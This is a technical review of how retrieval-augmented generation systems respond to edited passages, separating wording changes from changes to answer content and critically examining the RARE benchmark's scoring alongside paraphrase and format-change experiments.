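# How lexical overlap and answer relevance shape the robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to perturbed documents

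## Wording and answer content as two properties of a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document collection before it answers a question. Without these passages, the model has only what it learned in training. Es, James and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ragas* that such a model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and that even the largest models struggle with facts that their training text rarely mentions. Both limits apply, for example, to a question about a mid-sized company's profit last year.

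A RAG system has two main parts. The retriever ranks the passages in a collection and chooses which ones to pass to the generator, a language model that reads them with the question and writes the answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, built a fairly typical system on Wikipedia. An embedding model turned each question and each of about 92.3 million paragraphs into a vector, a long list of numbers meant to capture the text's meaning. The retriever ranked the paragraphs by how close their vectors were to the question's vector and kept the first five different pages in the ranking. The generator received those pages and the question in a prompt and wrote a short answer.

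Ross and colleagues wanted every question to come with a gold passage (a passage known to contain the correct answer, in their case a whole page). For 933 of their 2,391 questions (39%), the top five retrieved pages included no gold page, so they replaced the fifth with one. This figure may slightly overstate how often retrieval missed the answer, since some pages without the gold label also contained it.

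*RAG-TESTER* (2026), a work on automated testing of RAG systems, lists possible causes of a wrong answer besides the generator, including bad text extraction, badly placed passage boundaries, inaccurate embeddings, retrieval errors, truncated context and poor prompts. A perturbation test narrows down the cause. The experimenter deliberately changes a passage (the perturbation), keeps the question, prompt and generator the same, and checks whether the answer changes. Whether it *should* change depends on the edit, so the experimenter has to fix the expected reply in advance, which is sometimes an abstention (a statement that the answer is not available).

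An edit to a retrieved passage can change its wording, whether it contains the answer, or both. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed treating these as two separate dimensions, lexical relevance and answer relevance, in their benchmark *RARE*.

### Counting shared words

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common, so what it measures depends on which texts are compared. Overlap between an edited passage and the original shows how much the edit changed the wording. Overlap between a passage and the question shows how well the passage matches the question in a keyword search. An edit can change one of these a lot and the other hardly at all.

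For two passages, a common measure is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or in words, the shared words divided by all the distinct words in either text. The result runs from 0 to 1. It works well for texts of similar length and badly for a question and a passage: a seven-word question can share at most seven words with a passage of two hundred, so the score can't rise above 0.035 even if every word of the question is there. For that comparison it makes more sense to take the share of question words found in the passage:

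C(Q, P) = |Q ∩ P| / |Q|

where Q and P are the distinct words of the question and the passage. Both measures ignore word order. "Northfield sued Southgate" and "Southgate sued Northfield" have a Jaccard similarity of exactly 1.

In this invented example, the question is "What was Northfield's net income in 2024?" and the original passage reads "Northfield reported net income of $48 million in 2024". The table gives six variants of that passage, counts "Northfield's" as "Northfield", and ignores capitalization.

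| Variant | Overlap with the original (Jaccard) | Share of question words | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *High overlap* | | | |
| Northfield reported net income of $48 million for 2024 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 4/7 = 0.57 | present |
| Northfield reported net income in 2024 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5/7 = 0.71 | absent |
| Northfield reported net income of $84 million in 2024 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/7 = 0.71 | wrong |
| *Low overlap* | | | |
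| In 2024 Northfield's profit after tax came to $48 million | 5/14 = 0.36 | 3/7 = 0.43 | present |
| Northfield opened two plants in 2024 and hired 300 people | 3/16 = 0.19 | 3/7 = 0.43 | absent |
| In 2024 Northfield's profit after tax came to $84 million | 4/15 = 0.27 | 3/7 = 0.43 | wrong |

Most of these variants have names. "Northfield reported net income in 2024" is an answer-removed passage, which is a gold passage with its answer taken out and little else changed. The version with $84 million in the original wording is an answer-swapped passage, in which a specific wrong answer replaces the right one. The profit-after-tax sentence with $48 million is a reworded passage, which keeps the answer but states it in different words. The sentence about the plants is a distractor, which looks relevant because it has the right company and year but does not contain the answer. The variant at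 the top, where "for" replaces "in", is a placebo edit for the swap, because it also changes one word but leaves the answer unchanged.

The swapped passage has a Jaccard score of 0.80 against the original but gives the wrong figure, while the reworded passage scores 0.36 and gives the right one. The swapped passage also shares more words with the question, five of the seven against three. Filtering passages by word overlap would therefore keep the false figure and discard the true one. No Jaccard threshold can separate the swap from the placebo edit, which has the right figure and exactly the same score. The share of question words doesn't identify the right passages either, because all three low-overlap variants score 3/7, whether they give the right figure, a wrong figure or no figure.

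The mismatch is worse in passages of realistic length. If a passage has 200 distinct words and an edit replaces the one figure that answers the question, the Jaccard similarity between the two versions is 199/201, or 0.99, but the edited passage gives the wrong answer.

### Embedding similarity

Most modern retrievers compare vectors and count no words at all. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

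cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Because training pushes texts with similar meanings toward similar vectors, "profit after tax" can land near "net income" without a word in common. Neither word-count formula can register that.

The evidence suggests that embedding similarity does not reliably reward the right answer while forgiving differences in wording. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested models on triplets: a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a decoy that reuses most of its words but means something else. A model passes if its embeddings of the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the decoy's. Models trained to produce embeddings were near-perfect when the decoy differed in a named entity, but struggled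 when it differed in an attribute, such as colour or size, or in a relation, such as who did what to whom.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For the question of who owns over 15% of a company, for example, one candidate gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the correct candidate closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

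That test requires the model to recognise that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than noticing that 48 and 84 differ. But the Northfield question is worse in another respect, because its only number is the year and nothing in it favours $48 million over $84 million. Even a perfect measure of how well a passage matches the question would therefore give no reason to choose the true passage over the swapped one. Telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer from another source.

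### Checking whether the answer is there

From here on, answer relevance means whether a passage contains the answer to the question. There are three common ways to check it.

String matching searches the passage for the text of the known answer. It takes little compute but produces both false negatives and false positives. For example, a search for "$48 million" misses a passage that gives the figure as "$48m" and accepts one that reports spending of $48 million on a new factory. Entailment is a stricter test that uses a model trained to decide whether a statement, here "Northfield's net income in 2024 was $48 million", follows from the passage. The third method uses a judge model, a general-purpose language model given written instructions to read the question and the passage and decide whether the passage answers the question.

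*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared string matching, an entailment model and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 115 cases labelled by people. String matching got 93 right, the entailment model 95, and Gemini 107 with one worked example in its prompt. The difference between the first two is negligible, which suggests that plain string matching works better than one might expect. Of the passages the entailment model accepted, 94% deserved it, but the model accepted only 73% of the passages it should have.

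Joren and colleagues labelled whether a passage supports *some* plausible answer, even a wrong one, because they wanted a check that works on live questions, where nobody has the correct answer. The swapped Northfield passage fully meets that standard, which makes these scores harder to interpret, especially for perturbation tests. The standard also put the entailment model at a disadvantage in the comparison, because that model was given the official answer and checked only for that answer.

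A judge model therefore needs to be given the known answer to catch a swap. Ross and colleagues set theirs up this way to check whether each gold page still supported its known answer after they had rewritten it. The share of pages that do is the rewriting method's answer retention. They also used a judge model to grade the generators' answers, because exact match marks a correct reply as wrong whenever its wording differs from the reference answer. *RAG-TESTER* warns that judges' verdicts are probabilistic and can be wrong or inconsistent, so a person still needs to check a sample.

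The phrase "answer relevance" also has a second meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the Ragas evaluation toolkit it describes the *generated answer*, not the passage, and asks whether that answer addresses the question. The procedure of Es and colleagues runs backwards from the answer: a language model writes n questions to which the answer could be a reply, an embedding model compares each one with the real question, and the score is the average similarity,

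AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

where q is the real question and the qᵢ are the invented ones. The measure leaves factual accuracy out on purpose. A reply of "Northfield's net income in 2024 was $84 million" should score close to the maximum, since the obvious question behind it is the one the user typed. This sense is still current: *ragR* (2026), a RAG package for the R programming language, reports answer relevance with the same meaning.

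### What the right reply is

The table of variants combines two levels of overlap with three states of the answer, giving six kinds of passage. The level of overlap should not affect a good system's reply, so the reply should be the same for both passages in each pair that shares an answer state ($48 million, $84 million or no figure). The correct reply depends on the state of the answer and on two facts that are not in the passage.

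A generator's closed-book answer is the one it gives with no passages in its prompt. The four generators that Ross and colleagues tested answered between 40% and 52% of the questions correctly closed-book. For Joren and colleagues, the ideal model answers correctly when the passages and its own knowledge together contain enough information to do so, and otherwise abstains or asks for more.

The prompt's instructions also affect whether a model follows an edited passage. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same edited passages under two prompts. The "Strict" prompt tells the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even when they appear mistaken, while the "Soft" prompt lets the model's prior knowledge override them. In one case, the model correctly answered Tomb Raider without documents, then received a passage edited to point to Uncharted. It kept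 its answer under the Soft prompt but switched to Uncharted under the Strict prompt. Both replies followed the instructions, but a scorer who counts only correct answers would call the model robust under the Soft prompt and fragile under the Strict one.

For Northfield, the sensible replies come out like this:

| Closed-book answer and instruction | Answer present | Answer absent | Answer wrong |
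|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book, may use own knowledge | $48 million | $48 million | $48 million |
| Right closed-book, must rely on the passages | $48 million | abstain | $84 million |
| Wrong or missing closed-book, either instruction | $48 million | abstain | $84 million, for want of any reason to doubt it |

The column for wrong answers is the debatable one. When the generator has no knowledge of the figure and its only passage plainly states $84 million, no reader could do better than repeat it, so it is unreasonable to count that answer as a failure of robustness. A second passage with the true figure would change this, since the generator would then have a conflict to detect. Even $48 million in the top row looks right only because the experimenter knows which figure is false. Companies sometimes restate their accounts, and if Northfield had corrected its 2024 result to $84 million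 after the model's training ended, the generator would receive the same prompt, but the $48 million it learned in training would be wrong.

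## A benchmark that varies wording and answer content separately

RARE, a benchmark in which Zeng and colleagues vary wording and answer content separately, draws its questions from specialist documents. The finance questions use annual reports that S&P 500 companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The economics questions use the OECD's surveys of national economies, and the policy questions use reports from recipients of US federal housing grants. The filings and housing reports cover 2024 and 2025, and the surveys run from 2020 to 2025. Questions about such recent, technical material are harder for a generator to answer from memory. The generators that Ross and colleagues tested could often answer Wikipedia questions that way.

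Zeng and colleagues' project page lists 527 documents (199 filings, 114 surveys and 214 housing reports) and 48,295 questions. An earlier version of the paper gave 400 documents and 48,322 questions. The change looks more like a corrected count than new data, because the earlier version's statistics table already listed 527 documents. That table also listed 1,027 multi-step economics questions in the test set, compared with 1,000 in each of the other two domains, and the 27 extra questions equal the difference between the two totals. The scores below come from the earlier version.

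### From documents to questions

Zeng and colleagues cut the documents into 39,754 passages of about 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), without splitting any table or paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read runs of consecutive passages and extracted facts as triplets of an entity, a relation and another entity. For example, it might take "inflation", "is" and "2.9% in 2023" from the survey of Luxembourg. The model also had to copy out the sentence that supported each triplet, which ties the eventual answer to a particular passage. Together the triplets form a knowledge graph, a network with entities as nodes and relations as links. Merging the graphs of separate documents allowed a question to span several of them.

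One link yields a single-hop question, such as what Luxembourg's inflation was in 2023. Multi-hop questions combine links into a chain (A leads to B, which leads to C), a star (several facts about one entity) or an inverted star (several entities that share a fact). One example chain in the prompts links a fuel-tax plan to reliance on combustion-engine cars, and that reliance to transport emissions. The question asks which forward-looking tax trajectory would cut the main driver of those emissions. In principle, answering it requires both facts, but the question already contains most of the expected answer, "forward-looking fuel-tax trajectory".

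Zeng and colleagues discarded multi-hop combinations that a single passage could answer. A second language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded the remaining questions from 1 to 5 on clarity and correctness, and also graded the multi-hop questions on reasonableness. They kept only questions that scored above 3 on every scale. The pipeline needs no manual work, so the benchmark can grow as new filings appear, but it relies solely on one model to catch another's mistakes.

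For the experiments they took 6,000 questions, 1,000 single-hop and 1,000 multi-hop from each domain.

### Two edits and a real search

Each question comes with its gold passage, or several if it is multi-hop. Zeng and colleagues made an answer-removed version by deleting the sentence or words that contain the answer. They made a reworded version by back-translation, in which a language model translates the passage into another language and back.

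The remaining document condition uses the passages that a search returns. Three embedding models (E5-Large-Instruct, Jina-Embedding-v3 and Stella-En-1.5B-v5) serve as separate retrievers, and each supplies its top three passages. According to the project page, this condition also includes re-ranking, which reorders the initial results. Retrieved passages can have any combination of wording and answer content, which makes this condition realistic but hard to interpret.

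The benchmark also changes the questions in four ways: character errors, word-level changes such as typos and synonyms, altered grammar, and added irrelevant information. A language model alters the grammar and adds the irrelevant information.

The nine generators tested were two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and GPT-4.1 in its full, mini and nano sizes. All date from 2024 or 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to newer systems. Each ran at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a short answer.

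### Which reply counts as robust

The expected reply depends on the passages and on whether the generator gets the question right closed-book:

| Passages in the prompt | Right closed-book | Wrong closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | correct answer | correct answer |
| Reworded | correct answer | correct answer |
| Answer-removed | correct answer | "no such info" |
| Retrieved, answer present | correct answer | correct answer |
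| Retrieved, answer absent | correct answer | "no such info" |

The same rule holds when the question has typos or extra material. Retrieved passages have to be judged on whether they contain the answer, and Zeng and colleagues do not describe how they did this. The judgment is harder for multi-hop questions, because a search can return only one of the two passages that the answer depends on.

Four scores follow from the rule. Let φ(q, d) be the generator's reply to question q with passages d, and let a be the reference answer. The function f is 1 if the reply is the expected one and 0 if it is not. (Written as f(φ, a), it appears to depend only on the reply and the reference answer, but it also depends on the closed-book result and on whether the passages contain the answer.) Overall robustness averages over every pairing of a question version with a set of passages, including the originals:

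Overall = (1 / |Q||D|) Σ_{q′∈Q} Σ_{d′∈D} f(φ(q′, d′), a)

Query robustness holds the gold passage fixed and averages over the altered questions:

Query = (1 / |Q′|) Σ_{q′∈Q′} f(φ(q′, d_gt), a)

Document robustness keeps the original question and averages over the edits made to the gold passage:

Document = (1 / |D′|) Σ_{d′∈D′} f(φ(q, d′), a)

Retrieval robustness also keeps the original question, and averages over the three retrievers' results:

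Retrieval = (1 / |D_ret|) Σ_{d′∈D_ret} f(φ(q, d′), a)

These are success rates under altered conditions. They do not measure how much a generator's performance dropped relative to the original question and gold passage, and the results table has no column for that baseline.

### The scores

| Generator | Document | Query | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.472 | 0.549 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
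| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.506 | 0.627 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.446 | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.490 | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.499 | 0.586 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.469 | 0.631 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.363 | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.395 | 0.612 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.438 | 0.645 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Document robustness ranges from 0.363 to 0.506 and query robustness from 0.549 to 0.645. Zeng and colleagues conclude that document robustness is consistently the weakest point, whatever the generator's size or design. Their table supports this for seven of the nine generators. The other two are weakest on retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.337 on retrieved passages and 0.472 on edited ones, and GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.351 and 0.395.

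All nine generators score lower on edited passages than on edited questions, by 8 to 22 percentage points. However, every edited question still comes with a gold passage that answers it, whereas half of the edited passages have lost their answer. The gap therefore partly reflects the difference between handling a typo and handling missing information, and is much weaker evidence that documents as such are more fragile than questions. Zeng and colleagues also cite an analysis of variance, a test of whether differences between group averages exceed what chance would produce, and read the higher p-value for question edits as evidence of a smaller effect. But a p-value also depends on the number of cases and on how widely the scores vary, so it does not measure effect size.

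In the query column, the gold passage is always present, so the expected reply is always the correct answer and the score measures accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 64.5%, which means it failed on more than a third of the questions despite having the gold passage. The altered questions may explain some of these failures, but multi-hop reasoning, flawed reference answers and strict scoring could all contribute, and each of those would lower the document scores too.

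Three generators (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4.1-nano) score higher on retrieved passages than on gold passages with an altered question. The retrieval score gives credit for abstaining when the search has missed the answer, and abstaining can be easier than solving the question. This is a likelier reason for the difference than search results being easier to read than the gold passage.

Retrieval also dominates the overall score. The set D appears to have six members: the gold passage, the two edits and the results of the three retrievers. If so, and if altering the question matters little, the overall score should be close to

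(Query + 2 × Document + 3 × Retrieval) / 6

For GPT-4.1 this gives 0.5415, against a published 0.542. The formula comes within 0.003 of the published figure for seven generators, and within 0.013 for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. The fit confirms that the document score covers only the two edits, so half of the overall score comes from uncontrolled search results. The overall robustness ranking is therefore a weak guide to how a generator handles either edit. Qwen3-14B has the best overall score mainly because it has the best retrieval score, while Llama-3.1-70B has the best document score.

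This weighting also explains why GPT-4.1-mini has a lower overall score than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, although it does better on both altered questions and edited passages. The whole deficit comes from retrieval, where mini scores 0.351 and nano 0.567. Elsewhere, larger models mostly do better, up to a point. Within the Qwen3 family, document robustness rises from 0.446 at 4 billion parameters to 0.499 at 14 billion, then falls to 0.469 at 32 billion.

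Zeng and colleagues found the highest robustness on the finance reports and the lowest on the economic surveys. They attribute this to the standard terms and figures in company filings and the complex causal claims in the surveys. The scoring method could also produce this pattern, because a figure is easy to match exactly, while a correct answer about economic policy can be phrased in many ways. Single-hop questions scored higher than multi-hop ones in most domains and conditions, and the gap was larger for smaller generators.

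The table combines the two document edits into one number. Zeng and colleagues also plotted the document conditions separately, using the original question throughout, and described the pattern in words. Scores were significantly lower with reworded passages, passages without the answer, and passages from actual retrieval than with gold passages. The generators had particular trouble when the answer was absent and they should have either used their own knowledge or declined to answer. This is the paper's most useful finding for separating wording from answer content, but it would be far more useful with a number for each generator and edit.

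### An instruction that conflicts with the rule

The prompt instructs the generator to answer "strictly based on" the passages it receives. But if the generator answers a question correctly closed-book, the scoring rule requires it to give the correct answer even when the passages lack it. A generator that follows the prompt will therefore abstain when the answer has been removed from the passage, and lose the point.

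How much this matters depends on k, the share of questions that the generator answers correctly without any documents (closed-book). An obedient generator can score at most 1 − k on answer-removed passages, and at most 1 − k/2 on the two edits together. The conflict therefore lowers the combined maximum by 5 percentage points if k is 0.1, and by 25 if k is 0.5. Zeng and colleagues do not report closed-book accuracy for any generator, so the size of the distortion is unknown, but k should be fairly low because the documents are specialized.

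The paper has only one prompt for the generators. If the closed-book run also used that prompt, a generator that followed it would have abstained on every question, because it had no passages to base an answer on. The scorer would then have classed it as having no closed-book knowledge. The conflict would disappear from the scores, but the split by closed-book knowledge would measure how often generators ignored the prompt.

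The abstention instruction is also loosely worded. It tells the generator to reply "no such info" when the question is unrelated to the passage, but a passage with the answer removed is still plainly related to its question. In one worked example, the question is how many homeless people received emergency shelter in Pittsburgh, the passage covers the city's housing programmes without giving the number, and the sample reply is "no such info". A capable generator could infer the intended behaviour from this example, despite the instruction's wording.

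### Different failures, same score

Suppose three versions of a generator each get exactly half of the questions right closed-book. The cautious version answers correctly whenever the passages contain the answer and abstains whenever they don't. The confident version does equally well when the answer is present, but otherwise gives its closed-book answer, even when that is wrong. The poor reader follows the scoring rule perfectly on answer-removed passages but gets only half of the reworded ones right.

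| Generator | Reworded | Answer removed, known closed-book | Answer removed, not known | Answer removed, all | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Confident | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Poor reader | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

All three generators have a document robustness of 0.75, but they are not interchangeable for someone choosing a system. The cautious generator never states anything false, while the confident one gives a wrong answer to half of the questions whose answer is missing, which could be disastrous in financial work.

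Reporting the two edits separately would identify the poor reader but would not distinguish the cautious generator from the confident one, since both score 1.0 on reworded passages and 0.5 on answer-removed ones. Distinguishing those two requires also splitting the scores by closed-book knowledge. Zeng and colleagues needed that information to apply their rule, but then averaged over it.

The tie between the cautious and the confident generator also depends on setting k to one half. In general, the cautious generator scores 1 − k/2 and the confident one (1 + k)/2, so at k = 0.1 they score 0.95 and 0.55. The same two generators can look equally robust on familiar questions and very different on obscure ones, so document scores from two collections are hard to compare without knowing k for each.

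### What the edits did to the passages

Wording and the presence of the answer can combine in four ways, and the benchmark has controlled versions of three. The gold passage has the original wording and the answer. Back-translation changes the wording and deletion removes the answer, but no edit does both. Some retrieved passages have different wording and no answer, but they also differ from the gold passage in topic, length and source. Without a controlled version of the fourth combination, the benchmark can't show whether removing the answer does more harm when the wording is original or when it is changed. For instance, a generator might guess more often when a passage closely matches the question, because the missing answer could be harder to detect.

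The two edits also don't put a specific wrong answer into a passage. Zeng and colleagues want to test conflict between a model's knowledge and its documents, among other problems, but only the retrieval condition can contain such a conflict, and only by accident.

The paper also gives no measurement of lexical overlap for either edit. Back-translation may return a passage nearly word for word, particularly one full of figures and standard accounting terms, or it may recast every sentence. The same drop in score would be much more alarming after a mild change than after a drastic one. Deletion also varies, depending on whether it removes "the answer sentence" or only the answer's words. In the Northfield example, removing "of $48 million" leaves five of the seven question words in place, while removing the whole sentence leaves none.

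Zeng and colleagues also don't report whether the back-translated passages still contain the answers. If the translation garbles a name or rounds off a figure, the passage no longer supports the reference answer, and the scorer counts the generator's failure as a lack of robustness. The quality check by Claude 3.5 Haiku can't detect this because it assessed questions against the original passages.

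Deletion needs the opposite check, that the answer can no longer be recovered from the passage. In one of the worked examples in the generator prompt, the passage gives the 2024 sales of A. O. Smith, a maker of water heaters, as $3,818.1 million, and adds that this was $34.7 million less than the $3,852.8 million of 2023. If only the 2024 figure is deleted, it can still be calculated from the other two. A generator that did this calculation would give a correct, well-supported answer, but under the rule it would lose the point unless it could also give the figure closed-book. Company reports often repeat a result in a table, in the paragraph below it and in a comparison with the following year. Deleting the whole sentence would solve the problem in this example, but not if the same figure appears in a table a few lines away. The effect of removing the answer is also hard to isolate without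 a placebo cut of the same size elsewhere in the passage.

### The test for a correct answer

Zeng and colleagues standardised each reply and its reference answer, then marked the reply correct if the two matched exactly or one contained the other. Otherwise, they converted both into vectors with the embedding model E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct and marked the reply correct if the cosine similarity was above 0.9. They chose this combination so that harmless paraphrases would still count as correct.

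Both steps can go wrong. If the correct answer is Luxembourg's 2.9% inflation, a reply of 12.9% could pass the matching step because it contains the string "2.9%". The embedding step looks even riskier because so many of the benchmark's answers are numerical, and the embedding models that Deng and colleagues tested chose the right figure barely more often than chance. Two sales figures in the same format, one of them last year's, could easily have a similarity above 0.9. A correct but longer description of Luxembourg's free public transport could also fall below the threshold. Zeng and colleagues report neither a comparison of the scorer with human judgments nor results at another threshold, so the scorer could be too lenient or too strict overall.

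Scoring errors also affect some conditions more than others. "No such info" is a fixed phrase that is easy to recognise, while a correct answer can take many forms. An overly strict scorer would therefore lower scores more on reworded passages, where every expected reply is an answer, than on answer-removed passages, where many expected replies are abstentions. This could make the generator appear weak to rewording when it is not.

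### How much of the shortfall the faults can explain

A rough calculation shows that the conflict between prompt and rule can't by itself account for the low document scores. GPT-4.1's document score of 0.438 means its scores on the two edits add up to 0.876. Suppose rewording did no harm, which is close to what most experiments in the next section find, and GPT-4.1 therefore scored 0.645 on reworded passages, as it did on altered questions. Its score on the answer-removed passages would then be 0.231.

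Now suppose that GPT-4.1 obeyed its prompt perfectly and abstained every time the answer was missing. Its score on those passages would be 1 − k, so it would have to know 77% of the answers closed-book. That is hard to believe of a model that got only 64.5% right with the gold passage in front of it. The same calculation gives between 59% and 84% for the other eight generators, and for seven of them the result is again higher than their accuracy with the gold passage. (For Llama-3.1-70B it is about 62%, against 63%.)

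Damage from back-translation doesn't make it plausible that the generators are perfectly cautious either. If GPT-4.1 knew 20% of the answers closed-book and always abstained without support, it would score 0.8 on the answer-removed passages and would have to score 0.076 on the reworded ones, which would mean back-translation had ruined nearly every passage. Incomplete deletions could explain part of the shortfall, since generators lose points for finding an answer that survived, but they could explain all of it only if most deletions had failed.

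It is therefore very likely that these generators often answered when neither the passage nor their own knowledge supported an answer, which agrees with the pattern Zeng and colleagues describe in their plot. The calculation is much less informative about wording. GPT-4.1's true reworded score could be 0.645 or 0.5 and still be compatible with everything in the table, and the difference between those two scores is the entire effect of rewording.

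## Experiments that reword a passage and keep the answer

Ross and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on its own. For each of 2,391 questions, they kept the same five retrieved Wikipedia pages and changed only the form in which the generator received them. They tested the original pages and thirteen transformed versions, which cut, summarised or restated the text. The generators were four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

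The design depends on a step called gold injection, which inserts a gold page whenever the search missed one. Without this step, a wrong answer might only mean that the correct answer never reached the generator. Since every prompt starts from pages that contain the answer, a transformation can do harm either by deleting the answer or by leaving it in a form that the generator handles badly. Answer retention, measured with Qwen 2.5 32B as the judge model, distinguishes these two cases.

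Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each paraphrased every paragraph and kept the headings. Both models also broke the pages into lists of single facts. A much harsher method scored each sentence against the question with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and kept about 100 words around the best match. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Form of the pages | Length | Answer retention | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
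|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
| Paraphrase by Gemma | 103.3 | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Fact list by Llama | 121.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| Pruned words (LLMLingua2) | 47.0 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Snippet chosen by a ranking model | 3.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
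| Snippet chosen by BM25 | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| No pages (closed-book) | – | – | 40.0 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |

Qwen answered 81.3% of the questions correctly from the original pages, and 80.5% and 81.2% from the two sets of paraphrases. Its accuracy fell to 60.7% with the BM25 snippets, which kept the answer in only 52.8% of the gold pages. The pattern was the same for Gemma and Llama. Paraphrasing changed the three generators' accuracy by between -1.2 and +0.1 points.

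Pruning is a tougher test of wording than paraphrasing. LLMLingua2 deletes individual words until about half the text is left. The pruned text is incoherent, but it kept the answer 98.5% of the time. The same three generators scored 2.3 to 4.2 points lower on it, a much smaller drop than when the answer was lost.

### How much a flat average can hide

Ross and colleagues checked each difference with McNemar's test, which suits two sets of answers to the same questions. The test ignores every question on which the two versions agree. If b questions went from right to wrong after the change and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is

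χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. None of the paraphrase results for Qwen, Gemma or Llama reached that level.

Paraphrasing still changed some answers. Qwen's accuracy fell by 0.8 points with Gemma's paraphrases, a net loss of about 19 questions. For that loss to miss significance, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong (b + c) must be at least 94, since 19²/94 is 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level. That is at least 4% or so of Qwen's answers, and most of these changes cancelled out. If a tenth of the answers changed, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy would be about 1.3 points either way, so the experiment could miss a real loss of one point but not a loss of ten.

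Accuracy also fell much less than retention. Between the original pages and the BM25 snippets, retention dropped by 46 points and Qwen's accuracy by 21. Ross and colleagues offer two explanations: the generators already knew some answers, and some of the other four pages also contained the answer, as a manual review confirmed. They leave open whether these explain the whole gap.

A rough calculation suggests that memory alone could. Let r be retention, a the accuracy when the answer survives, and k the closed-book accuracy. If lost answers are spread evenly over the questions, and the generator falls back on memory whenever the answer is missing, then

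accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·k

For Qwen, a is about 0.82 and k is 0.40, so the expected accuracy with BM25 snippets is 0.528 × 0.82 + 0.472 × 0.40, or 62%, close to the actual 60.7%. The same calculation gives 64% for Gemma and 67% for Llama, but they scored only 58.3% and 58.9%. Pages without the answer may have led these two models away from answers they could give from memory, or the snippets may have lost the answers to harder questions.

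### The generator that preferred paraphrases

Mistral-Nemo does not fit the pattern. It scored 84.8% with only the gold page in its prompt, 80.8% with five copies of that page, and 73.9% with the usual five pages. Extra length or repetition therefore lowered its score by 4 points, and replacing the copies with other pages lowered it by another 7. Its closed-book score was ordinary, so a lack of knowledge does not explain this result.

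Gemma's paraphrases raised its accuracy by 3.1 points even though they were slightly longer than the originals. Thirteen transformations and four generators made 52 comparisons, so two or three should pass p < 0.05 by chance, but Gemma's gain passed p < 0.001. Llama's paraphrases raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points, which was not significant. Ross and colleagues could not identify what about Gemma's wording helped. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the versions that significantly helped Mistral-Nemo ranged from 3% to 103% of the original length.

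These results all come from small models answering single-fact Wikipedia questions. The same judge measured retention and accuracy, so a rewrite that made an answer harder for the judge to detect would lower both scores.

### Changes below the level of meaning

*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the changed answers instead of averaging over them. A spurious feature is a property of a passage that does not affect its meaning, such as its file format or the complexity of its sentences. The paper's testing framework, SURE, changes one such feature of a retrieved passage and compares the generator's answers to the same question before and after the change.

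They used 1,000 questions, half of which the generator Mistral-7B could answer without retrieved passages, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They edited the passages by changing the style, paraphrasing, reordering sentences, converting the text to a format such as HTML, or adding a date or web address. They then used a language model to check that the original and edited versions each followed from the other, and string matching to discard passages in which the wording of the answer had changed. These filters remove bad rewrites, whereas the retention score used by Ross and colleagues counts them.

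The following results are for Mistral-7B on gold passages, with questions it could answer closed-book.

| Change to the passage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler style | 7.3% | 7.7% | +0.3 points |
| Paraphrase by a larger model | 5.9% | 6.5% | +0.6 |
| Sentences in random order | 4.5% | 3.7% | −0.8 |
| YAML format | 4.8% | 4.4% | −0.4 |
| JSON format | 8.0% | 3.5% | −4.5 |
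| HTML format | 9.3% | 3.7% | −5.6 |
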